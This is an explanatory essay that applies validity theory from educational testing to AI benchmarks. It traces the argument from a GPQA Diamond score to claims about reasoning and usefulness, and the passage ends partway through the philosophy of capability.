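# Benchmarks as educational tests: how a score on a dataset is read as evidence of general capability

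## How a test score comes to stand for more than the test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be biology questions, photographs to label or bugs to fix in a program, and the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a new model. Few readers care about the tasks themselves, and they take the number as a sign of a broader ability, such as reasoning well or doing part of somebody's job. People read school exam scores in much the same way, and several decades of research on testing people have produced terms and methods for deciding when such a reading is sound.

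An examiner who gives a pupil a forty-word vocabulary test wants to know how many of the many thousands of words found in print the pupil knows, but cannot ask about all of them. If the examiner draws the forty at random from a dictionary of 20,000 words and the pupil knows thirty, the best estimate is that the pupil knows about 15,000 words in the dictionary. The same score would not support that estimate if the examiner had picked only rare words, or if a teacher had drilled the class on the list the week before.

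Each word on the test is an item, meaning one question or task. The dictionary is the domain, the whole range of tasks that the items represent. Schools often go further and treat the score as a sign of verbal ability, which is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that the examiner infers from scores. An examiner could measure a pupil's vocabulary size by asking about all 20,000 words, but could not settle the pupil's verbal ability by counting, because somebody must first decide what verbal ability includes. An admissions officer may instead use the score to predict first-year grades. Grades are then the criterion, an observable outcome outside the test that the score should predict.

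Evidence for one of these readings is not evidence for the others. A random draw of words supports the estimate of 15,000 but does not show whether the score predicts grades. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* therefore define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity in this sense belongs to an interpretation, and the *Standards* reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Three American professional bodies, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published the *Standards* jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

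A score can also be reliable without being valid. If the pupil would score about thirty again tomorrow on forty equivalent words, the score is reliable, but it may reliably measure the wrong thing. A test of verbal ability that consists only of definitions doesn't test whether pupils can follow an argument. Testing specialists call this kind of omission construct under-representation. If the print is so small that pupils with poor eyesight lose marks, the scores differ for a reason unrelated to verbal ability, and specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance.

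### The parts of the analogy

The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmarks are the same general kind of measurement instrument as psychological and educational tests.

| Educational test | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Item | Data instance: one question, image or task, with its correct answer |
| Examinee | Model, together with its settings and tools |
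| Test score | Accuracy, or another average over the data instances |
| Trait, such as verbal ability | Capability, such as mathematical reasoning |
| Test specification | Benchmark design: what the tasks cover, in what proportions, and how to score them |

When a person sits an exam, it is usually clear who took it. A model can take the same test with more or less computation per question, or with and without a search engine, and its score may change with these conditions. The test-taker is therefore the model plus its settings and tools. A capability is what a system can do across a domain, beyond the items it has met, and it is the construct that people most often infer from a benchmark. Philosophers disagree about whether a capability is a real attribute of the system or a convenient summary of its behaviour.

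Practice in the two fields differs most in the last row. Publishers of school tests write a specification before anyone writes an item. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: the background concept, which includes all the loose meanings of a word like "reasoning"; the systematized concept, which is one explicit version of it; the instrument, which consists of the items and the scoring rule; and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine learning researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. A benchmark built this way may still contain excellent questions, but readers have no explicit definition they could use to check whether those are the right questions.

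Tailoring a benchmark to a domain means stating what the domain covers and writing the items from that statement. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) does this for American school science. Its domain is the Next Generation Science Standards, a widely adopted account of what pupils should learn, with twelve areas for middle school and twelve for high school. For each area, the researchers had a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) write about a hundred questions with answers, split almost evenly between recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning. Three other models judged whether each answer was right and whether the question fitted its standard, and the researchers discarded items if the judges disagreed or all three rejected them.

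The middle-school benchmark ended with 1,078 items, and filtering had changed its balance. Recall questions were slightly the largest of the three groups before filtering and the smallest after it, with 329 items against 376 conceptual and 373 applied. A former science teacher then reviewed the items and found that they fit the standards imperfectly. Even a careful specification does not guarantee items that match it, but it makes the mismatch visible and ties the score to defined areas of secondary-school science in the United States. Schroeder and colleagues also interpret the scores narrowly, arguing that they reflect observed performance rather than an underlying competence.

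### From one prediction problem to reasoning in general

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, benchmarks began as a check on AI researchers' large promises, not as tests of general ability. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of AI research, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Projects of this kind disappointed, government funding shrank, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military agency that had paid for much of the work, needed a way to tell whether any of it was making progress.

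DARPA introduced the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. An organiser defines one prediction problem, publishes data that anyone may use to build a system, and keeps other data hidden until the evaluation. The systems are then ranked by a fixed metric on the hidden data. The resulting score supports only a modest claim. In MNIST, a later benchmark that follows the same pattern, systems identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. If the hidden images are a fair sample, a system that labels 99% of them correctly will misread about one in a hundred further images from the same source. Current methods reach about 99.87%, but people don't take this as evidence that the systems understand arithmetic.

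With language models, scores became less closely tied to one defined problem. Developers train these models to predict text, but people use them for almost anything, so performance on any single prediction problem can't define a good model. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says developers instead test for abstract skills such as "reasoning", on the assumption that these will help across a wide variety of tasks. Human exams provided ready-made questions, and people carried over the habit of reading the results as they would a person's. The brief cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for its model GPT-4 on graduate exams. It also warns against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, because such reasoning takes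 adaptability and common sense that the problems do not test.

The titles of newer benchmarks encourage the same habit. MMLU, for years one of the most common tests of language models, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including international law and nutrition. After models passed 90% on it, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) offered a harder successor, called Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. An examination for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it somewhat ironic that researchers now base grand claims about general intelligence on benchmark scores, since DARPA adopted benchmarks to get away from such claims.

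### GPQA Diamond and four readings of one score

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) shows the difficulty well because its questions are good. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it published a table of results that gave a score of 87% on GPQA as the evidence for "graduate-level reasoning". Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, singles out that line in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* and adds that other developers do the same. But David Rein and colleagues built GPQA as material for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check themselves.

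*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how GPQA was built for that purpose. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled people without that expertise answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. The questions are called "Google-proof" because these non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than thirty minutes per question on average. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

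The two human figures are for the full set of 448 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of a firm that tests models independently of their developers, wrongly applies them to Diamond, and this mistake affects any comparison between models and people. Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so their record can't show how a new expert would score on it.

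In a sample item on the *GPQA* page of the UK government's library of AI evaluations, the model must choose which of four energy differences, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, would allow a physicist to distinguish two energy levels clearly. Its score is the share of the 198 items it answers correctly.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. In October 2026 the highest score on Artificial Analysis's list was 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Just below it, at 96.1%, was the same model with a different setting for how much effort it spends. Differences this small don't show which setting is better. In the UK library's own runs, a score of 92.9% had a standard error (the typical error from using so few questions) of 1.8 percentage points. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated",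 meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the questions to distinguish them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent record of results, lists a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Saturation spoils the benchmark as a way of ranking the leaders. It leaves open what a high score means in the first place. Suppose that a model scores 90%. Somebody might offer that score in support of any of these claims:

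1. The model answered about 178 of these 198 questions correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of new questions correctly, if similar specialists wrote them and the same filter selected them.
3. It is capable of graduate-level scientific reasoning.
4. It would be useful to a working scientist.

Validity theorists break the argument from a score to a claim into separate steps, each with its own conditions. Counting a model's correct answers requires little beyond a sound answer key. Extending the result to new questions also requires assuming that the model had not seen the old ones before and that 198 questions are enough to represent the rest. Ordinary checks can test both assumptions. Arguing that the score shows graduate-level reasoning is harder, because such reasoning is a construct, and someone has to say what it consists of and why four-option questions in three sciences would reveal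 it. A claim that the model is useful to a scientist requires a criterion outside the test, such as hours saved or experiments that work.

Reuel considers the inference from a Diamond score to "graduate-level reasoning" far too broad. The items are all multiple choice and cover only three subjects, and she thinks they do not necessarily test any form of reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, by contrast, describes Diamond as demanding "deep, multi-step scientific reasoning". The argument for that description is that capable people with a search engine failed to answer the questions, so answering them must take more than looking something up. Reuel's view is the stronger one, at least until there is other evidence, because the failed searches show only that a non-expert cannot find the answer in about half an hour. A language model has learned from far more text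 than anyone could read in that time, and we cannot tell from the searches how much of its score comes from recall.

The claim about usefulness does not follow from the claim about reasoning, either. A scientist has to choose the question, run the experiment and notice when a result looks wrong, and none of these is a multiple-choice task. A system might also save a laboratory a lot of tedious work without reasoning at graduate level. Reuel mentions a humbler use, help with high-school homework. This use needs evidence beyond a high GPQA score too, because explaining an answer to a sixteen-year-old is a different task from picking the right option.

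Buyers use such readings to choose a model, developers use them to steer training, and regulators use them to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Reuel points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", and developers of models classified this way have considerably heavier obligations.

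## Validity theory: the steps from a score to a claim about capability

Psychologists faced the same problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association had to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. They already knew two kinds of evidence. A test can predict a criterion, as when a score on a block puzzle may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer doesn't care about manipulating blocks. A test can also sample a domain, as the forty words sampled the dictionary. Neither kind was enough for a test of anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome counts as anxiety itself, and nobody can list every anxious act and draw forty at random. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained what evidence could support such a test.

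### Constructs and the laws around them

Cronbach and Meehl describe an invented test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) This correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat at a failed exam. Other correlations in the example help decide between the two explanations. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains these results much better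 than ambition does.

The argument works only because people already believe that threats provoke anxiety, that friends can see it, and that it interferes with thought. Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of linked laws a nomological network. Its laws relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, and constructs to each other. The laws may be statistical, but at least some must involve observable things, or no result could count against the construct. On this view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws that involve it. Psychologists know only some of those laws, so the meaning of the word is only partly settled.

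A construct can stop depending on the evidence that first supported it. People first judged temperature by how hot things felt. Mercury thermometers agreed only roughly with touch, but observers agreed well with each other on the readings, which also revealed regularities, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, and people now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. No comparable theory yet connects a language model's answers to its reasoning.

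When a prediction from the network fails, the test, the theory around the construct or the design of the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A researcher may act on a guess about which one it is, but Cronbach and Meehl say that a practical user should stop when a proper study gives negative results, and that the burden of proof is on whoever proposes the test. They add that people can validate a test together only if they mean the same thing by the construct. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Readers differ in a similar way over "reasoning" in language models. Some take it to mean getting hard questions right, and others take it to mean working out answers in a way that would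 also work on unfamiliar problems.

Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that two measures have in common. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36% (0.60²) is a lower bound, though a tentative one, because the test and the problem might share something other than creativity. These two correlations leave a range from 36% to 84%, which more studies would narrow.

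People can draw many inferences from the same score, some sound and some not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore call it naive to ask whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The current *Standards* likewise treat validity as a property of an interpretation.

### One judgement and two threats

In 1955 construct validity was one of four kinds of validity, used where prediction and sampling were not enough to validate a test. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test producer Educational Testing Service, expanded it to cover all of validity. In a 1989 chapter for the handbook *Educational Measurement*, he treated evidence about content and prediction as parts of a single judgement about what a score means and whether it suits a purpose.

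An example from a paper he published in 1975 shows why he thought the separate kinds of validity inadequate. A teacher dictates a list of words and a pupil misspells them. The list may be a perfect sample of the words the class has studied. The teacher can safely report that the pupil failed to spell them, but not yet that the pupil is unable to, because the pupil may be deaf, inattentive or unwilling. "Unable" is a claim about a construct, and good sampling doesn't rule out the other explanations for the errors. Low scores for language models raise the same problem. A model that reaches its output limit before it states an answer will fail the item even if it could have solved it.

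Messick grouped the main threats to the meaning of a score into two kinds, construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the leading benchmark in image recognition, has examples of both. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that each photograph carries only one of 1,000 labels, although by one estimate about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible labels. Recognising the various things in a picture is part of classifying images, so a score based on one label per picture under-represents the construct by leaving this out.

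The ImageNet contest's scoring rule added irrelevant variance to the scores. A model had five guesses and was marked correct if any of them matched the official label. Given a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer" along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan got full marks. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign got nothing, even if the photograph showed the dog in a street where every guess was reasonable. The difference between the two scores partly reflects the contest's rule rather than how well each model classifies pictures. Tests for people have the same problem. Cronbach and Meehl cite a data-interpretation test whose scores reflected both reasoning skill and a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question.

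Designers find it hard to cover a construct fully without also measuring things irrelevant to it, because broadening a test tends to add more of both. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the irrelevant factors are difficult to spot because they can raise scores as easily as lower them.

### Kane's chain of inferences

If every kind of evidence bears on one large judgement, a person with a test to validate may not know where to begin. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, complained that many discussions of construct validity lumped all the issues together and so discouraged people from trying. In the approach of Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, the validator first writes down the reasoning that leads from the answers to the conclusion, as a series of inferences with their assumptions. This is the interpretation/use argument. A second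 argument, the validity argument, then weighs the evidence for each assumption. (Denny Borsboom and colleagues reject the whole approach and treat validity as a causal relation between the attribute and the scores.)

For the pupil who knew thirty words out of forty, the first inference is scoring, which goes from what the pupil wrote to the mark of thirty. It assumes that the marker accepted right definitions and rejected wrong ones. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing in simulated settings, lists the wording of items and the selection and training of raters among the relevant evidence. If a second marker gave the same answers twenty-four, this step would fail, and no later step could correct the error.

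Generalization is the step from the mark of thirty to the share of the dictionary that the pupil knows. It assumes that the sample of words is fair and large enough. With only forty words, even a random sample has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the estimate of 15,000 words has a range of about 12,300 to 17,700. A very different mark on a second random sample of forty words would count against the inference, and so would finding out that the pupil had already seen the list.

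The next step, extrapolation, extends the claim beyond the test. A teacher may conclude that the pupil will understand these words in a newspaper, which assumes that pupils who can define a word on request also tend to understand it in a sentence. Making the test more like reading can support this inference, as can comparing its scores with how well pupils read. However large and fair the sample was, the inference fails if many high scorers misread articles containing the words they had defined.

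The step from the score to verbal ability is a theory-based inference, and the work of Cronbach and Meehl applies to it. It requires a theory of what verbal ability is and what else a person who has it should be able to do, such as follow an argument or learn new words quickly. The inference becomes doubtful if those predictions fail, or if a rival explanation, such as a home full of books, predicts the results equally well.

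Finally, a school may decide to put every pupil who scores thirty or more into an advanced class. This decision assumes that the rule does more good than harm, treats different groups of pupils fairly and has no bad effects on the school as a whole. It would not be justified if evidence showed that the chosen pupils learn no more in the advanced class, or that teachers had stopped teaching literature in order to drill word lists.

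Testing specialists dispute whether this last step belongs to validity at all. Messick included the social consequences of testing in his single judgement of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, support for a score's meaning and support for its use. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in keeping consequences within a full validity analysis, but they also hold that a sound interpretation doesn't by itself justify a use, and that a use can be rejected without casting doubt on the interpretation. For someone reading benchmark results, this separation matters more than the terminology, because the use needs its own evidence whichever side is right.

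Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which nobody can cross if one span fails. Doubts also accumulate from step to step. If four steps each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, all four would be sound only about 66% of the time. Examining the weakest step is therefore the best use of a validator's effort, and that step seldom has the most published evidence.

### The scheme adapted to machine learning

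Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general idea in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, imply the inference I that someone wants to draw. If two people accept the same scores but disagree about what a model can do, they must therefore disagree about A. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the larger inferences into five smaller ones and give conditions for each.

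| Inference | From what to what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | From the score on a benchmark to the expected score on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | From this benchmark to other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and kinds of data; scores are informative about other ways of scoring |
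| Conceptualization | From a set of benchmarks to the task in general | The problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the scoring reflects success at the task |
| Predictability | From the best scores of many models to the best score possible | The models are diverse and the dataset large; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | From performance on the task to a rule for action | The rule reflects what is useful; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

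The first row is ordinary statistics. Write f(x) for a model's answer to item x, y for the correct answer, and ℓ for a rule that counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error on a benchmark with n items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the error people want to know is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that the same source could produce. Under the three conditions, the law of large numbers brings the first quantity closer to the second as n grows. The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Developers who adjust their systems in the light of earlier results on the same items break the first one, for example, yet the estimate can sometimes survive with a wider margin of error.

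The table has no row for scoring, since Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss labels and scoring rules under conceptualization. For benchmarks it seems better to keep scoring as a separate first step, as Kane does, because an error in the answer key makes the score wrong before anyone generalizes from it to the wider task. The table also has no row for capabilities such as legal reasoning. For these, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow two further conditions from Kane: there must be a plausible theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, and the items must sample the observable behaviour that the theory connects with it. They concede that these conditions are hard to meet, since nobody knows to what extent anything like human cognition occurs in a language model.

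In their procedure for applying the scheme, researchers define the inference they intend, specify the conditions that must hold for it to be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They then repeat the steps with the narrower inference.

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, one of their two case studies, illustrates the last step. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 American families for fifteen years, and the challenge was to predict six outcomes for the children at fifteen, including school grades. Entrants submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. These low scores may reflect the limits of the data rather than an inherent unpredictability in life outcomes.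 The data held 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, which is too few to learn from well, and later interviews with forty of the families revealed causes that the survey had missed. One girl had better grades than the models predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that many outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

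### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim and ask whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can only infer. If an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one person might conclude that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and another that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the first claim reasonably well supported and the second much less so, for the reasons in the Stanford brief and because human reasoning also includes awareness of one's own thinking. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence for it has to be.

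Their easy case may be harder than they suggest. They say that Olympiad problems often draw on advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra, but the problems don't require university mathematics. Still, anyone can test the claim about the textbook by giving the system the textbook questions, while no equally direct test exists for expert reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a claim is inferred directly from the measurement or through a construct. One could predict textbook scores directly from Olympiad scores, because systems good at one have usually been good at the other, or one could argue that Olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning and that a system with mathematical reasoning will do well on textbook problems. The second argument needs all the support that a theory-based inference needs. When somebody has a particular use in mind, the direct argument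 is usually less work and safer.

Constructs are still hard to avoid. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in new and even unique situations, for which no correlation with the test exists. Buyers of general-purpose language models also can't list in advance everything their staff will ask. Freiesleben and Zezulka defend capability tests because users need something more general than a separate test for every task. That generality is useful only if the construct predicts performance on tasks outside the test, which researchers have to show.

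### A 90% score on GPQA Diamond, step by step

The count of about 178 correct answers out of 198 depends on a correct answer key and on software that reads the model's choices properly. Diamond's key is unusually well supported because both expert checkers agreed with it on every item, although they could have made the same mistake as the question writer. If the key were wrong on five items, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score 97.5%, and some of the model's twenty apparent errors might be correct answers.

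Leaked answers can make a benchmark score a misleading forecast for new questions. Suppose a model answered 178 of 198 questions correctly, a score of 90%, but had memorised the answers to 100 of them. It would then have answered 78 of the other 98 correctly, and that rate of about 80% would be the better forecast for questions it had never seen. A larger benchmark wouldn't help if the additional answers had leaked as well.

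If no questions leaked, the precision of the score depends on the number of items. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 198, or 2.1 percentage points, so the model's expected score on similar questions probably lies between 86% and 94%. This assumes that the 198 items are independent draws. If a specialist wrote several questions on one favourite topic, those questions provide less independent evidence and the true margin is wider. The range applies only to new questions that pass the same filter as Diamond's, not to whatever a graduate student in chemistry happens to ask.

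Extrapolating from Diamond to other science tests assumes that a model will do as well when the format and subject change. Removing the four answer options would by itself lower scores slightly. A model that knew 87% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would average 90% with the options and about 87% without them. Its score might fall further if it had been eliminating implausible options instead of working out the answers. The weaker claim that the better of two models on Diamond will also be better on other science tests could still hold. Image classifiers have kept their ranking on new sets of pictures while their scores dropped. Only results on other science tests could show whether these models do the same.

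A claim about graduate-level science questions in general, rather than particular tests, also requires an argument about coverage. That argument has to establish that three subjects represent the natural sciences and that questions chosen for being hard to look up represent graduate-level questions. The second assumption looks doubtful, because much of what graduate students need to know is easy to look up.

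Claiming that a score shows graduate-level scientific reasoning requires a theory of what else a system with that ability would do. The theory might predict that the system would still succeed if the quantities in a problem changed, would ignore irrelevant details, and could explain why each wrong option was wrong. If the score came mostly from recall, success should fall sharply on the altered problems. As electric shocks and career aims did for test X, these predictions separate two explanations that fit the original score equally well. Even a sharp fall wouldn't be conclusive, because the altered problems might simply be harder.

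Suppose finally that a laboratory adopts a rule of buying any model that scores above 90%. The rule is sensible if the models it picks save more time than they waste. It should also serve the laboratory's different groups, but an overall score can hide a failure to do so, because all twenty of a model's errors might be in chemistry. The wider effects depend on how developers respond. If they train their models to do well on Diamond, the consequences are those of coaching pupils for an exam. Cronbach and Meehl relay a way to judge such coaching. If it improves schoolwork along with the scores, the exam still measures what it did before, but if it improves only the scores, the exam is a poor measure of ability in school.

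The laboratory's decision doesn't have to depend on a claim about reasoning. If records showed that models with higher Diamond scores had saved scientists more hours, the laboratory could use the benchmark as the employer uses the block puzzle, regardless of what the benchmark measures. But it would need those records, and they would have to include models like the ones now on sale.

### Narrowing the claim

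One objection to this kind of validation is that nobody could finish it. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that their framework makes substantial demands and that even stating the intended inference can be difficult. They say the most ambitious claims will often fail, because the broader an inference is, the more conditions it needs and the more evidence could count against it. The people who quote a score have usually not built the benchmark, so they can't control the choice of items or keep the answers secret. Salaudeen and colleagues add that no single checklist could resolve every issue of validity. Psychologists are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months.

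Both groups answer that when the evidence falls short of a claim, the claim can be narrowed rather than abandoned. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that Olympiad accuracy can support a modest claim about mathematics even though it doesn't adequately measure reasoning. For Diamond, "graduate-level reasoning" could become "correctly answers about nine in ten four-option questions of this kind, in three sciences, provided that the answers had not leaked". The narrower claim is still informative, and it is specific enough for a critic to know how to challenge it.

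Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence works well for researchers, who can choose their claims. It helps a buyer or a regulator less, because they have a particular question that the narrower claim may not answer. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model will find flaws in its experiments learns little from a carefully limited claim about multiple-choice questions. How much evidence is enough also depends on the consequences of being wrong, as Freiesleben and Zezulka argue. A school trying out a homework helper can accept more doubt than an agency deciding which models need supervision.

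A claim narrowed after seeing the results may fit only the chance features of one set of items. Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data for any reinterpretation of a test, and the four-step procedure likewise starts again when an inference is constrained. If a model does badly on Diamond's chemistry questions and its developer then claims only graduate-level physics ability, the developer has fitted the claim to the 198 questions already answered and needs new physics questions to test it.

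## Philosophical analysis: what a capability is and whether one test can measure general capability

Even a narrow claim about physics ability leaves open what "ability" refers to. The same question arises for a much simpler skill, adding two positive two-digit whole numbers. There are 8,100 such sums, counting 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately. A test-taker that gets 180 of 200 randomly chosen sums right scores 90%. Which evidence matters depends on whether that score refers to an average over all 8,100 sums, refers to something inside the test-taker that produces the answers, or is only a useful basis for predictions.

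### What a score could refer to

On the most modest account, a capability is average performance over a domain, so the 90% estimates the share of the 8,100 sums that the test-taker would get right. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a language model's capabilities in this way, with the condition

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the mark that model M receives on question q with prompt wording p, and E is the average over many questions and wordings. The model has the capability if this average stays well above a baseline τ and changes little when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability separately for each task, counting a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it with limited compute is high enough to rule out lucky guesses.

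On this account, evidence of a capability must come from a fair and sufficiently large sample of tasks. A single failure is weak evidence because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, the wording may have been ambiguous or the software may have misread the answer. How the test-taker reaches its answers doesn't matter, so a printed table of all 8,100 sums would have the full capability.

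People who find that conclusion absurd usually think of a capability as a real attribute that causes the scores. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set two conditions for a test to be valid for measuring an attribute: the attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the scores. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. This directly contradicts Cronbach and Meehl, who held that those relations give a construct much of its meaning.

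A correlation isn't enough for them. Among primary-school children, for example, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But learning words doesn't make feet grow, so shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that the two conditions can also fail separately. We may be confident that a trait exists but unsure whether it affects the measurement, or we may doubt that the trait exists. For reasoning in language models, both conditions are arguably in doubt.

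Causal evidence comes from changing something and seeing how the model's answers change. A researcher might disable the part of a model that supposedly does addition, then check whether the model gets sums wrong but still spells correctly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, describes a way to get causal evidence without altering the model's internals. The model attempts a task on its own, then with the correct results of the preliminary steps supplied, and then with false ones. If it fails a geometry problem alone but solves it when given the angles, the trouble lay in reading the diagram, which an overall score would not show.

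A third possibility is to treat a capability as a summary that people keep because it helps them predict results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks to place models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single numerical scale, even where two models never took the same test. It uses the scale to measure and forecast the speed of AI progress. People can use such a forecast without believing that each model contains a corresponding quantity. To support the scale on this account, researchers would have to show that it predicts results not used to build it, and does so better than simpler summaries. However, a prediction can stop working without warning. Shoe size helps predict vocabulary among children of different ages, but it would be almost useless in a class where every child was the same age. Similarly, a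 scale built on models trained in one way might fail for models trained in another.

If the test-taker turns out to use the printed table, these accounts lead to different conclusions. The 90% is still valid as an average, but it doesn't show that the test-taker has a procedure for adding. Whether it is useful for prediction depends on which sums are being predicted, since the table will work perfectly well for further two-digit sums and fail on every three-digit one.

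Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Borsboom's causal account and Kane's chain of inferences as complementary. The causal account describes what validity is, and Kane's describes how people can come to know about it. That seems right if the attribute exists. If it doesn't, Kane's approach would still allow a narrower reading of the score, but on Borsboom's account the test would have nothing to measure.

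### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin take a philosophical account of what it means to say that a person can do something and adapt it to language models. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he has this ability, he still has it in a badly lit room, even though he makes mistakes there. He could also sort a whole collection perfectly without having the ability, because he had memorised the label on each vase or because the forgeries happened to be the most battered ones.

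Harding and Sharadin suspect that most machine learning practitioners work with a simple definition, on which a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably does it. This takes care of the bad light but not of the memorised labels. They therefore add a condition about trying. Write φ for the task. A model is able to do φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds:

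if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at φ, then the model succeeds at φ.

The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. For a model, "directed at φ" replaces the "trying" we attribute to a person, and it doesn't require a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin propose testing for it by changing the input and observing the model's behaviour. The output should change if the difference in input matters to φ and stay the same if it doesn't.

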